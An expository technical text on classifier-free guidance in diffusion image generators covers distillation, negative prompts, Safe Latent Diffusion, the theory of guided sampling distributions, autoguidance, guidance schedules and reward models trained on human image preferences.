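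A judge who sees one image from each method cannot tell whether a method makes nearly the same image every time. The DALL·E 2 paper therefore asked people to judge diversity separately. At the high guidance scales GLIDE needed for photorealism, DALL·E 2 produced more diverse images than GLIDE did, with comparable photorealism and caption match. Losing variety can also mean more stereotyped images. Nichol and colleagues found that a smaller GLIDE model produced more pink toys for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys" and often produced Western stereotypes for "a religious place". They observed that classifier-free guidance amplified the model's biases, though they gave no figure for the effect.

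### Where human preference comes in

The guidance rule strengthens the effect of the prompt. It uses no human judgments of images, even though people preferred the guided ones. The implicit classifier measures how strongly an image indicates its caption, so two images that indicate the caption equally well get the same value even if everyone prefers one of them. For the prompt "a chair", good lighting or a pleasing composition raises this value only if it helps to distinguish pictures captioned "a chair" from other pictures. The unguided model may also favor attractive images, but only because its training data contained more of them.

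Developers' or users' taste enters directly only through the choice of γ. Nichol and colleagues set it by asking people. The DALL·E 2 paper tuned its sampling settings with a small model trained to predict people's judgments of photorealism. Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022) remark in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models* that the best strength "is often a user preference". But γ is a single number that can only strengthen or weaken the pull toward the prompt, so it cannot specify what people like about an image.

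### Two predictions at every step

Classifier-free guidance runs the full diffusion network twice per step, while classifier guidance runs it once and adds a much smaller classifier. Comparing them at equal numbers of steps therefore favors classifier-free guidance, as Ho and Salimans acknowledge. Their FID of 2.43 at 128 × 128 pixels took 256 steps, about as many as Dhariwal and Nichol used. With 128 steps, which Ho and Salimans consider the fair comparison, their best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than Dhariwal and Nichol's 2.97 with classifier guidance. On ImageNet, then, the advantage of classifier-free guidance was convenience more than image quality for a given amount of computation.

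The cost still matters, and *IB-Flow* (2026) gives the same doubling as a reason to build guidance into the network. The usual way to do this is guidance distillation, in which a second network, the student, learns to produce the combined prediction in one pass. In Meng and colleagues' version:

1. The student starts as a copy of the original model, or teacher, with γ as an extra input.
2. Each training step draws a noisy image and a random γ between 1 and 5.
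3. The teacher makes its two predictions and combines them with the usual rule.
4. The student trains to match the combination, again with squared error.

This halves the computation in each step. A further stage reduces the number of steps by repeatedly training a new student to do in one step what the last one did in two. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels and γ = 1.3, the teacher needed 1,024 steps with two passes each to reach an FID of 2.36. The student reached 2.05 in 8 steps with one pass each, 256 times fewer network evaluations. At γ = 5, the student was slightly worse than the teacher, with an FID of 26.62 against 23.94. A single step was too few, giving an FID of 14.85 at γ = 1.3.

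The random γ in step 2 matters because a student trained at only one scale may be inaccurate at others. Suppose a student instead keeps both predictions and trains only on their combination at γ = 4.5. An error of 0.35 in its conditional prediction and 0.45 in its unconditional one would cancel, because 4.5 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 0.45. At γ = 1, the combination is just the conditional prediction, so the full error of 0.35 would remain. *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance in On-Policy Diffusion Distillation* (2026) tracks the two errors separately for such a student, built on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and tests students trained at 4.5 on scales from 1 to 4.5.

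The open FLUX.2 family shows how differently recent models can handle guidance. Black Forest Labs' code repository, *FLUX.2* (2025), dates the 32-billion-parameter dev model to November 2025 and the smaller klein to January 2026. The company's model card, *FLUX.2-dev*, lists guidance distillation as a feature of dev, but its sample code still sets a guidance scale of 4, so users can adjust the strength. Klein comes in distilled and base forms. According to *FLUX.2 Klein*, documentation from the hosting company Prodia, the distilled form makes an image in one to four steps and has no guidance setting, while the base form runs ordinary classifier-free guidance for 50 steps.

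According to a copy of its model card hosted by YuCollection, the base form produces more diverse outputs than the distilled models. The card includes no measurement of this, and the distilled models also take fewer steps, so guidance may not be the only cause.

### Negative prompts

The second prediction costs time, but it can also do useful work. Nothing requires it to come from an empty caption. If the user supplies a description n of what the image should not contain, such as "blurry", the sampler can use the prediction for n in place of ε_uncond:

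ε̂ = ε_n + γ(ε_cond − ε_n)

A negative prompt replaces the unconditional prediction with one conditioned on an unwanted description, n. The implicit classifier becomes p(x_t | c) / p(x_t | n), so guidance favors images that are more probable under the prompt than under the unwanted description. The replacement prediction can also come from a different model, such as a deliberately worse one or one trained on images that people rejected. Later sections discuss both ideas.

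An obvious use is to keep violent or sexual content out of images. The drawback is that a negative prompt changes the whole picture, including parts that have nothing to do with the unwanted content. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, tried to limit the change by keeping the empty caption and adding a third prediction, ε_S, for a fixed list of about twenty unwanted subjects, including violence, nudity and drug use:

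ε̂ = ε_uncond + γ[(ε_cond − ε_uncond) − μ(ε_S − ε_uncond)]

The weight μ varies by position in the image code. It is zero where ε_cond − ε_S is above a threshold λ, so those positions get ordinary guidance. Elsewhere it grows with the size of the difference, up to a cap of 1. (The published formula has "max", but the surrounding explanation implies "min".) The milder settings also apply no correction in the first few steps, so that the overall composition can form. All but the mildest setting build up momentum where the correction keeps pointing in the same direction.

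In the earlier example, 0.3 and 0.5 gave 1.8 at γ = 7.5. If ε_S is 0.6 at that position, the prompt and the unwanted subjects both raise the value. With μ = 1, the result is 0.3 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.45, so guidance now lowers the value. If ε_S is 0.1 instead, the prompt raises the value and the unwanted subjects lower it. With a low threshold, Safe Latent Diffusion leaves the result at 1.8, whereas a negative prompt would move it to 3.1. At the strongest setting, the threshold is so high that the correction applies here too and gives 3.3. This fits Schramowski and colleagues' observation that the strongest setting often behaves much like a negative prompt.

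### What Safe Latent Diffusion removed

Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts that real users had written for Stable Diffusion and that seemed likely to produce inappropriate images. Only 1.5 percent of the prompts were themselves toxic, so blocking bad words would have done little. They generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two automatic classifiers flagged it:

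| Method | Images flagged |
|---|---|
| No protection | 39% |
| Negative prompt | 18% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 29% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 19% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 13% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 9% |

The maximum setting removed more than three quarters of the flagged images. Schramowski and colleagues assume that most of the 9 percent of images still flagged were harmless, because the classifiers' false positive rate is about that high. That may be true on average, but the remaining flags were not spread evenly across prompts. The researchers estimate that if a user tries 25 of these prompts, the worst one would still have 60 percent of its images flagged at the maximum setting, compared with 96 percent without protection. Some prompts evidently still produced harmful images, or the classifiers were consistently wrong about them.

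A bias in the model was also reduced but not removed. When the prompt was a country's name followed by "body", more than 75 percent of the images for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35 percent across 50 countries. The strong setting cut these figures to 12 percent and about 9 percent, but the countries with the most nudity before still tended to have the most afterwards.

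The effect on image quality is less clear than the paper claims. FID rose from 14.43 to 18.76 at the maximum setting. In a survey, 62 to 64 percent of users rated the protected image as good as the original or better. Schramowski and colleagues interpret this as a slight preference for the protected image, but the figure includes ties, so most users who saw a difference may have preferred the original.

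Safe Latent Diffusion works only if the model has learned what the unwanted subjects look like, and Schramowski and colleagues point out that reversing the sign would produce more of them. It cannot stop users of an open model from generating these subjects, because they can change the sampling code. It also fits poorly with guidance distillation. A distilled model normally makes one prediction per step, and subtracting an unwanted direction requires running the network again, which cancels the saving in computation. For FLUX.2-dev, Black Forest Labs describes other measures: filtering the training data, fine-tuning the model to suppress certain concepts, and requiring users to filter or manually review content.

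## What guided sampling produces and why it looks better

Without guidance, an exact diffusion model draws its images from p(x | c). Guidance changes the score, so the images must come from some other distribution. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) use Gaussian examples that can be solved exactly to disprove the common assumption that this distribution is the tilted density from classifier guidance.

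### The tilted-density argument

The usual argument has three steps:

1. At each noise level, the guided score is the score of a density proportional to p_t(x)^(1−γ) p_t(x | c)^γ.
2. These densities are the noised versions of one tilted data distribution, proportional to p_0(x)^(1−γ) p_0(x | c)^γ.
3. A diffusion sampler turns the scores of a noised distribution back into that distribution, so guided sampling produces the tilted data distribution.

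Step 1 is true because the guided score, (1−γ)∇ log p_t(x) + γ∇ log p_t(x | c), is the gradient of the logarithm of the product p_t(x)^(1−γ) p_t(x | c)^γ. By Bayes' rule, this product is proportional to p_t(x) p_t(c | x)^γ.

Step 2 is false. Adding noise blurs a distribution, and blurring two distributions before raising them to powers gives a different result from blurring afterwards. Suppose all images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2, and the images with label c follow one with mean 0 and variance 1. Raising a bell curve to a power multiplies the inverse of its variance by that power, so the tilted distribution has an inverse variance of γ/1 + (1−γ)/2. Its variance is therefore 2/(γ+1), or 0.5 at γ = 3.

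If step 2 were true, adding noise of variance 1 (for simplicity, without shrinking the image by α_t) would give a variance of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. But the two noised distributions have variances of 3 and 2, and combining them gives an inverse variance of 3/2 − 2/3 = 5/6, so the variance is 1.2.

With noise of variance 10, the same calculation gives a variance of 9.43. Adding independent noise of variance 10 to any data produces a variance of at least 10, so this density isn't the noised version of any data distribution.

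Step 3 is therefore unsupported. Bradley and Nakkiran also solved the samplers' equations for this example and found that its conclusion is false.

### Two samplers, two wrong answers

Let v be the variance of the noise. The guided score in this example is proportional to x, so the deterministic sampler only rescales x as it goes:

dx/dv = (x/2) [γ/(1+v) + (1−γ)/(2+v)]

The solution is proportional to √((1+v)^γ (2+v)^(1−γ)). Following it from very high noise down to v = 0 gives outputs with variance 2^(1−γ). The stochastic sampler also has an exact solution, whose outputs have variance (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ−1).

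| γ | Tilted target | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3875 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.235 | 0.143 | 0.011 |

Without guidance the two samplers agree. With guidance they produce different distributions, both narrower than the target. The deterministic sampler's variance halves every time γ rises by 1, while the stochastic sampler recovers some of the lost spread from its fresh noise. At large γ, the stochastic sampler's variance is about half the target's. (Bradley and Nakkiran write "about twice", but their formulas give half.)

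Guidance can change the output even when the tilted target is nearly the same as the original. In another of their examples, one class forms a cluster around −3 and the other around +3. An ideal classifier is almost certain about nearly every clean point, so tilting hardly changes the class at −3. Both guided samplers still shift the mean of that class, and the deterministic one also makes its distribution lopsided. This happens because the clusters overlap at high noise, which makes the guidance strong there even though the finished samples would be unambiguous without it.

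Chen, Xu and Bu (2026) found a similar result for two-dimensional data with two clusters in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*. At γ = 5, the guided samples formed clouds that were too narrow, and some landed where real data are rare.

For the deterministic sampler, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the correction that the tilted density needs. With v as above, the output density is proportional to

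p_0(x)^(1−γ) p_0(x | c)^γ · exp(−½ γ(γ−1) ∫ ‖d_v‖² dv)

Here d_v is the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores, measured along the path that ends at x. An output becomes less likely if the two scores differed greatly along that path. In the bell-curve example at γ = 3, the tilted density is proportional to exp(−x²) and the correction is also exp(−x²). Their product, exp(−2x²), has a variance of 0.25, which matches the table.

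Jiang and Ma tested the formula on ten points arranged in a circle, where the label doubles the probability of four neighboring points. Tilting would favor those four points equally, but in the guided samples at γ = 9, the least common of the four appeared only a tenth as often as the most common. The formula predicted the sampled proportions to within about 2 percentage points in total variation, a measure of how much probability is in the wrong place. Sampling from the tilted density requires a further correction, such as reweighting many samples run in parallel, which a later section describes.

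These examples have one or two dimensions, while images have many thousands. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of two clusters in which the errors in the mean and variance vanish as the number of dimensions goes to infinity. Guided images from real models still lose variety, so those models haven't reached that limit.

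### Denoising and sharpening in turn

Bradley and Nakkiran also explain what the stochastic sampler does instead, using Langevin dynamics. This older sampling method repeatedly moves a sample slightly along the score of a density and adds a little noise. After enough repetitions at a fixed noise level, the samples follow that density.

In a small step of size h, the deterministic sampler moves x by h/2 times the score. The stochastic sampler moves it by h times the score and adds noise of variance h. Write s_c for the conditional score, s_u for the unconditional score and s_γ for the guided score. The guided stochastic step splits into two parts:

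h s_γ + noise = (h/2) s_c + [(h/2)(2s_γ − s_c) + noise]

The term (h/2) s_c is an ordinary deterministic denoising step with no guidance, called the predictor. The bracket is one Langevin step, called the corrector. Expanding its score gives

2s_γ − s_c = (2−2γ) s_u + (2γ−1) s_c

This is the score of the noisy tilted density with γ replaced by 2γ − 1. So the guided sampler alternates between denoising toward the plain conditional distribution and sharpening toward a tilted one, whose exponent is 5 when the user sets γ = 3.

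This also explains most of the gap in the table. At γ = 3, the stochastic sampler's variance is 0.3875, while a tilted density with exponent 5 has a variance of 2/6 = 0.333. At γ = 7.5, the sampler's variance is 0.143, while a tilted density with exponent 14 has a variance of 0.133. The sampler therefore produces a distribution close to a tilted density with almost twice the intended exponent. The match isn't exact because the sampler takes only one Langevin step before the noise level changes.

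The result is exact for infinitely small steps, but it applies only to the stochastic sampler. Bradley and Nakkiran have no equivalent result for the deterministic sampler, which most people use. They also can't fully explain why the two samplers often give similar images in practice when the theory allows large differences. An example with three overlapping clusters suggests that the samplers' outputs become more similar with more classes and more overlap.

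### Magnified features and a central image

Pfrommer and colleagues argue that real networks are closer to having a simple unconditional distribution and a detailed conditional one, because unconditional models make much worse images than conditional ones. This is the opposite of the examples so far, where the label selects one simple piece of a detailed mixture. They model the unconditional distribution as a single bell curve with center μ̄ and covariance Σ, and the conditional distribution as a mixture of clusters with means μ_k and shares π_k. The clusters might be different poses of the same animal. Every cluster has covariance Σ and lies equally far from μ̄.

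For the deterministic sampler, the guided density then has a closed form:

p_γ(x | c) = W(x) · Σ_k π_k N(x; μ̄ + γ(μ_k − μ̄), γΣ)

W(x) = γ^(n/2) exp(−((γ−1)/(2γ)) ‖z(x)‖²)

Here n is the number of dimensions, z(x) is the starting noise that leads to x, and ‖z(x)‖ is its length in standard deviations.

With μ̄ at zero, the unconditional model contributes no velocity, so guidance multiplies the conditional model's velocity by γ. A larger mixture, with its clusters γ times as far out and γ times the variance, would have exactly this velocity. But the larger mixture would need starting noise with γ times the usual variance, and the sampler uses ordinary noise. W corrects for the difference by giving most weight to outputs that come from starting noise near zero.

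In this model, guidance therefore magnifies whatever distinguishes a cluster from the unconditional average and gathers samples around the output that zero starting noise would produce.

For example, suppose the conditional distribution has two equal clusters at −3 and +3, each with variance 1, and the unconditional distribution is a bell curve centered at 0. At γ = 3, magnification alone would move the clusters to −9 and +9, which is also where the tilted density would put them. The weight W pulls the clusters back inward, so the median of the right-hand cluster is about 8.1. The sampler therefore falls short of the target here instead of overshooting it. The direction of the error depends on how the conditional and unconditional distributions are related.

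Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that, however large γ becomes, the region that W favors stays at least as wide as one of the original clusters. They interpret this as a bound on mode collapse, the loss of whole kinds of output.

This bound is weaker than it seems because the clusters also move apart as γ rises, and it does not guarantee that guided sampling will still produce rare kinds of images. The one-dimensional derivation also works for unequal clusters. If the larger cluster starts with 60 percent of the samples, its share rises to 67 percent at γ = 3 and 81 percent at γ = 12, and approaches 100 percent as γ keeps rising.

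### Checking the predictions on real image models

Pfrommer and colleagues tested their predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 9-billion-parameter base version of FLUX.2 Klein, and ImageNet models they trained themselves. They grouped the unguided images for each prompt or class into clusters, then tracked how the images from the same starting noises changed as they increased γ.

The clusters moved outward from the unconditional average, as predicted, and showed no net movement in random directions. This supports magnification only weakly, because the researchers defined the outward direction by where the clusters were at γ = 12. The shape of the clusters is better evidence, because at high guidance they became lopsided, with a longer tail on the inner side, as expected from the weight W.

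To test most directly whether images gather around the predicted central one, the researchers chose prompts that allow two clear outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right. They generated 512 images per prompt at each of several guidance scales γ and had a vision-language model label them. The outcome in the central image became more common as γ rose, but the other outcome still appeared even at γ = 12.

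The plot of this result includes only the five prompts with the largest increases among those where the predicted outcome started below 60 percent, so a typical prompt probably changes less.

The central image is also an approximation. Starting from zero noise gave flat or striped pictures because the networks never see such inputs in training, so Pfrommer and colleagues started from ordinary noise with only the coarse patterns removed. The tests support the model's predictions about the direction in which guidance moves the images and the shape it gives the clusters, but they don't check the predicted size of these changes. Pfrommer and colleagues also acknowledge that equal covariances are unrealistic, since unconditional images should vary much more than images for one prompt.

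### Two possible reasons for better images

Bradley and Nakkiran point out two possible reasons why guided images look better. People may like the ideal guided distribution more than the real one, for example because it contains fewer cluttered photographs. Or guidance may compensate for errors in the trained network.

FID can help tell these apart because it compares the output with real images. A perfect model without guidance would match the real distribution, and guidance could only make its FID worse. So when guidance improves FID, it must be offsetting errors in the network or the sampler. Taste may add to the benefit, since GLIDE's judges preferred stronger guidance than was best for FID.

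Karras and colleagues propose an explanation of how guidance offsets the network's errors. The unconditional network has to cover every class at once and usually gets only a small share of the training, so it fits the data more loosely than the conditional network. Guidance pushes samples toward higher values of the learned ratio p(x_t | c) / p(x_t). Both densities fall with distance from the real data, but the unconditional one falls more slowly, so the ratio falls too. Guidance therefore pushes samples back toward the data, even when their flaws have nothing to do with the label.

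On a fractal-shaped dataset, guidance at γ = 4 removed the stray points that unguided sampling produced. It also removed entire branches of the shape, because it pushed samples away from the boundary with the other class.

### Guiding with a worse model

If guidance improves samples because of the quality gap between the two networks, the second network doesn't need to be unconditional. Karras and colleagues tested this with autoguidance, which keeps the ordinary guidance rule but replaces the unconditional prediction with one from a smaller, less trained model given the same label. Because both models have the same target, the difference between their predictions mainly shows where the weaker model makes larger errors, and no longer emphasizes the label.

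They used a small model with 280 million parameters and a large one with 1.5 billion. On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, each method reached these FIDs at its best settings:

| Guidance | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 1.91 |
| Classifier-free, all steps | 2.23 | 1.81 |
| Classifier-free, middle noise levels only | 1.68 | 1.40 |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 | 1.25 |

Autoguidance lowered the small model's FID by 1.22, compared with 0.33 for ordinary classifier-free guidance. The small model with autoguidance also scored better than the large model with any kind of classifier-free guidance.

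Autoguidance also lowered FID from 11.67 to 3.86 on a model with no labels, so a stronger match to the label can't explain that improvement.

Karras and colleagues found further support for this explanation by deliberately damaging the small model, which had an FID of 2.56. They first used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network. The FID rose to 4.98 at 5 percent dropout and 15.00 at 10 percent, but guiding the 5 percent model with the 10 percent model brought it back to 2.55. They saw the same recovery when they instead added noise to the network's input, where two damaged models with FIDs of 3.96 and 9.73 together reached 2.56.

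For guidance to help, the weaker model has to make the same kinds of errors as the stronger one, only larger. When one model had dropout and the other had extra input noise, guidance didn't help.

This requirement limits the method's use. Artificially damaging a model creates a useful guide only if the main model has the same damage, so this approach failed for an ordinary model. The best guide for the small model was a still smaller network with one sixteenth of the training, which added 3.6 percent to the training compute. But developers of large image generators rarely release early or smaller versions.

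The evidence for autoguidance so far is mostly FID scores. Karras and colleagues show text-to-image examples in which it keeps more of a picture's original style than classifier-free guidance does, but they leave tests with precision, recall and learned preference scores to future work. These results therefore don't show that people would prefer images made with autoguidance.

### Guiding only in the middle

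The other successful change in the table keeps the unconditional prediction but uses it for only part of the sampling run. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) set γ to its usual value between two noise levels and to 1 everywhere else.

A one-dimensional example shows why it helps to apply guidance only at some noise levels. The conditional distribution has two peaks, and the exact scores are known, so there are no network errors for guidance to correct. With γ = 6 at every step, the early, high-noise steps pushed samples far outside the data, and one of the peaks almost disappeared. Turning guidance off at high noise restored both peaks, while doing so at low noise changed little.

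The result also improves in the earlier bell-curve example if the deterministic sampler uses γ = 3 only after the noise variance has fallen below 1. The final variance rises from 0.25 to 0.56, much closer to the tilted target's 0.5.

On ImageNet, the large model got its best FID when guidance was on in only 6 of its 32 steps. The noise in those steps was between 0.19 and 1.61 times as strong as the image signal (σ_t/α_t in the earlier notation). The best guidance scale was 2.0 in this setup, compared with 1.2 when guidance was always on.

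Limiting guidance to a range of noise levels also improved FID from 3.04 to 2.40 for a different architecture. The best range for the small model stayed the same when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues halved or doubled the number of sampling steps. Skipping guidance outside the range also slightly reduces the computation needed for sampling.

The improvement came mainly from higher recall, with little change in precision, so it was mostly a recovery of variety. At high noise, strong guidance steers the samples for a prompt toward a few standard compositions before any detail exists. In Stable Diffusion XL, limiting the range let users raise γ to sharpen details without changing the layout and colors much.

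These results are consistent with those for autoguidance, which became somewhat less effective when it was limited to a range of noise levels. Guidance from a weaker model therefore seems useful at every noise level. The harm at high noise comes mostly from comparing models with different targets, one for images with a single label and the other for all images.

The best range depends on the metric. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also used a version of FID based on features from DINOv2, a newer network, the large model did best with a guidance scale of 2.9 applied at noise levels from 0.60 to 5.00. Tuning the range to a different metric may therefore change the balance of detail and variety.

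### Schedules that vary the scale

A limited range is a simple guidance schedule, a rule that changes γ during sampling. Jiang and Ma derive a smoother one from their formula for the guided distribution. When γ varies, the amount by which it exceeds 1 at each noise level determines how much that level contributes to the correction. The contribution is also proportional to β_t, the rate at which the forward process adds noise, which is typically 200 times higher at the noisy end than at the clean end. Constant guidance may therefore put too much emphasis on the early steps, which set layout and color. (The factor of 200 overstates the imbalance, because the conditional and unconditional scores also become more alike near pure noise.)

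Their schedule divides by β_t and then favors the middle of the run:

γ_t = 1 + C(γ − 1) α_t σ_t² / β_t

The factor α_t reduces guidance when little of the image is visible, and σ_t² reduces it near the end, where errors in the score grow. C keeps the average scale equal to γ.

Jiang and Ma compared this schedule with constant guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 8 sampling steps. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different images a set effectively contains, here out of 16 images per prompt:

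| γ | FID, constant | FID, schedule | Vendi, constant | Vendi, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.44 | 77.26 | 6.54 | 6.81 |
| 7 | 67.67 | 67.87 | 5.40 | 5.71 |
| 11 | 68.73 | 68.79 | 5.18 | 5.34 |
| 23 | 82.34 | 74.53 | 5.67 | 5.24 |

(These FIDs use only 1,000 images, so they aren't comparable with the ImageNet figures above.)

Raising the constant scale from 3 to 11 lowered the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different images in a set, from six and a half to about five for 16 images. At these scales, the schedule preserved slightly more variety but did not improve FID, which was clearly worse at γ = 3. It improved FID only under strong guidance. At γ = 23, color saturation was 0.332 with the schedule, almost the same as in real photographs, and 0.469 with constant guidance. Constant guidance had a higher Vendi score at that scale, which Jiang and Ma attribute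 to distorted images that differ from one another without being usefully varied.

Limiting guidance to a range of noise levels gave a poor result in the same comparison, with an FID of 110.89 at γ = 23. This is weak evidence about the method that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend, because Jiang and Ma used very different settings. They fixed the range to cover 60 percent of the noise levels and raised the scale within it to nearly 38 to keep the average at 23. The earlier gains came from a carefully chosen range and a scale of about 2.

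Chen and colleagues learn the schedule instead. They choose a tilted distribution of clean images as the target, with its own exponent λ, and adjust γ at each step to bring the sampler's actual output closer to it. They measure the gap by the KL divergence of the output from the target. Apart from a constant, this equals

−λ · (average log p(c | x)) + KL(output ‖ p(x))

where the average is over generated images. The first term rewards images that match the label, and the second penalizes moving away from the unconditional distribution. Both can be estimated from the two networks' predictions along the sampling path, so no one has to calculate the output density itself.

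Chen and colleagues report trade-offs that match or improve on those of constant guidance, on ImageNet and with Stable Diffusion XL. However, their objective penalizes lost variety fairly lightly. A sampler that reproduced half of the target distribution perfectly and never produced the other half would have a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats, because this form of the divergence averages over the images the sampler makes.

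## Reward models trained on human choices

In classifier-free guidance, people's taste enters only through the choice of γ. A reward model carries far more information about taste. It is a network r(x, c) that gives image x a score for prompt c, and its developers usually train it on choices that people made between pairs of finished images. (Half-denoised images are another matter, which comes up when a reward's gradient steers the sampler.)

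### From a choice to a number

A choice between two images shows which one won but not by how much. The usual way to get numbers from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent. A reward gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Chess ratings use the same formula in different units, so a gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points.

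Developers train the network by minimizing −log P, where P is the probability it assigns to the chosen image being preferred to the rejected one. If the network scores the chosen image 0.2 below the rejected one, P is 0.45 and the loss is 0.80. If it scores the chosen image 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31.

The model's predicted probability that a person prefers one image to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every image for one prompt changes none of these probabilities, so the training data don't set a common zero point across prompts. *Naïve PAINE* (2026) reports that the prompt affects the range of preference scores more than the choice of image generator does. A higher score on one prompt than on another is therefore weak evidence of a better picture.

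The model assumes that all images for a prompt lie on a single scale, that everyone shares this scale, and that choices are consistent apart from random error. Suppose 73 percent of people prefer A to B and 73 percent prefer B to C. The formula then implies that 88 percent prefer A to C. If most people prefer C to A, perhaps because C is the only one that follows the prompt, no set of scores for the three images can reproduce their choices.

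### Who chose, and between what

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used prompts written by real users and annotators recruited through a data company. The annotators rated each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the four to nine images for each prompt. A ranking of nine images yields up to 36 pairs.

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where people judged images generated from their own prompts. The app showed two images, the user picked one or declared a tie, and a new image replaced the loser. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on these choices to make a reward model called PickScore.

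For *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2), Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) employed 57 people to rank images from different generators and some real photographs. They used ChatGPT to remove style words from users' prompts because about 15 percent of the prompts in their source named the artist Greg Rutkowski.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) added images from newer generators and better photographs, and 9 to 19 people judged most pairs. It also used choices that Midjourney users had made among their own images. Its model replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model (a language model that can also take images as input).

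| Reward model | Who chose | Choices collected | Accuracy on held-out choices | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Hired annotators | 136,892 | 65.1% | 65.3% |
| PickScore | Users of a web app | 583,747 | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| HPSv2 | 57 paid workers | 798,090 | 83.3% | 78.1% |
| HPSv3 | Screened annotators, Midjourney users | 1.17 million | 76.9% | 76.5% |

PickScore's accuracy counts ties as half a point in some cases, so random guessing scores 56.8 percent instead of 50. The human figure beside it comes from friends and colleagues of the researchers, who guessed other people's choices without knowing what those people had in mind. PickScore's lead over them amounts to about a dozen of 500 test examples, little more than chance could produce, though Kirstain and colleagues call the result "superhuman". HPSv3's agreement figure is an average "convergence". That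 measure gives only 59.9 percent on HPSv2's data, so the figure isn't comparable with the 78.1 percent above it.

### What an accuracy of 65 percent means

HPSv2's high accuracy comes largely from easy comparisons. Its annotators agreed 93 percent of the time when one image came from GLIDE and the other from Stable Diffusion 2.0, but only 65 percent of the time between versions 1.4 and 2.0 of Stable Diffusion. On ImageReward's test set, where Stable Diffusion made all the images, HPSv2's accuracy falls to 65.7 percent, and HPSv3 reaches only 66.8 percent. These lower figures are more relevant to guidance, because a sampler has to compare images that the same model could make for the same prompt.

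Part of the shortfall reflects real differences between people. But a model that only matches the rate at which two people agree may still have room to improve. Suppose that in every pair, 78 percent of people prefer the same image. Two random people then agree 0.78² + 0.22² = 66 percent of the time, roughly ImageReward's figure, while a model that always picks the more popular image matches a person's choice 78 percent of the time. Real pairs divide people to different degrees, so the best possible accuracy on ImageReward's data is probably between 65 and 78 percent.

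Wu and colleagues' figures fit this reasoning. HPSv2 was more accurate than one person predicting another's preferences, but its accuracy was slightly below the 85.0 percent they measured for one person against the average ranking.

The larger network seems to account for most of HPSv3's gain. On HPSv3's own test set, a version built on CLIP scored 63.5 percent and one built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL scored 76.9 percent. Ma and colleagues also changed the loss so that the network predicts a mean and a spread for each reward instead of one number, but the larger network scored 76.3 percent even with the standard loss.

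Reward models are much better at ranking generators than at judging single images, because errors on single images partly cancel in an average. Xu and colleagues found that ImageReward ranked six generators in the same order as human judges. Kirstain and colleagues compared nine generators and found that PickScore's ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with the human ranking, while the ranking by FID had a correlation of −0.900, nearly the reverse of what people preferred. But a good ranking of generators doesn't show that a small rise in reward makes a particular image better.

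The datasets keep growing. *HPSv3++* (2026) continues the HPS line. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a Bradley-Terry model on about 5 million votes from the Arena leaderboard, where visitors compare images from more than 100 generators. The researchers filtered out careless voters and randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of training images to make the model less sensitive to these properties.

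### Scores that measure something else

Three other kinds of score often appear beside preference rewards, and they can disagree sharply. Take the prompt "three apples on a chair".

An aesthetic predictor scores an image without using the prompt. The widely used LAION predictor is a linear function of CLIP's image features, trained on people's ratings of single pictures, so it could give a beautiful landscape a high score even if the prompt described something else.

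A prompt-match score measures how well an image fits the text. Examples are the CLIP score from the GLIDE comparison and VQAScore, which is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows the text (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Bias at the End of the Score*).

GenEval checks images by rule. An object detector finds the objects named in the prompt, and the image passes only if their number, positions or colors match the prompt. Visual appeal doesn't affect the result, so a lovely photograph of four apples fails if the prompt specified three.

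A reward model trained on human choices learns to weigh beauty and prompt match as the people choosing did. On HPSv2's test set, the aesthetic predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, predicted 76.8 percent of choices, while plain CLIP predicted 65.1 percent and ImageReward 74.0 percent. Appearance evidently decided many of those choices. On Pick-a-Pic, the same predictor did no better than random guessing, so the weighting a reward model learns depends on the dataset. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes ImageReward as giving more weight to prompt match than PickScore does, and Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes picked the prettier image over the more faithful one.

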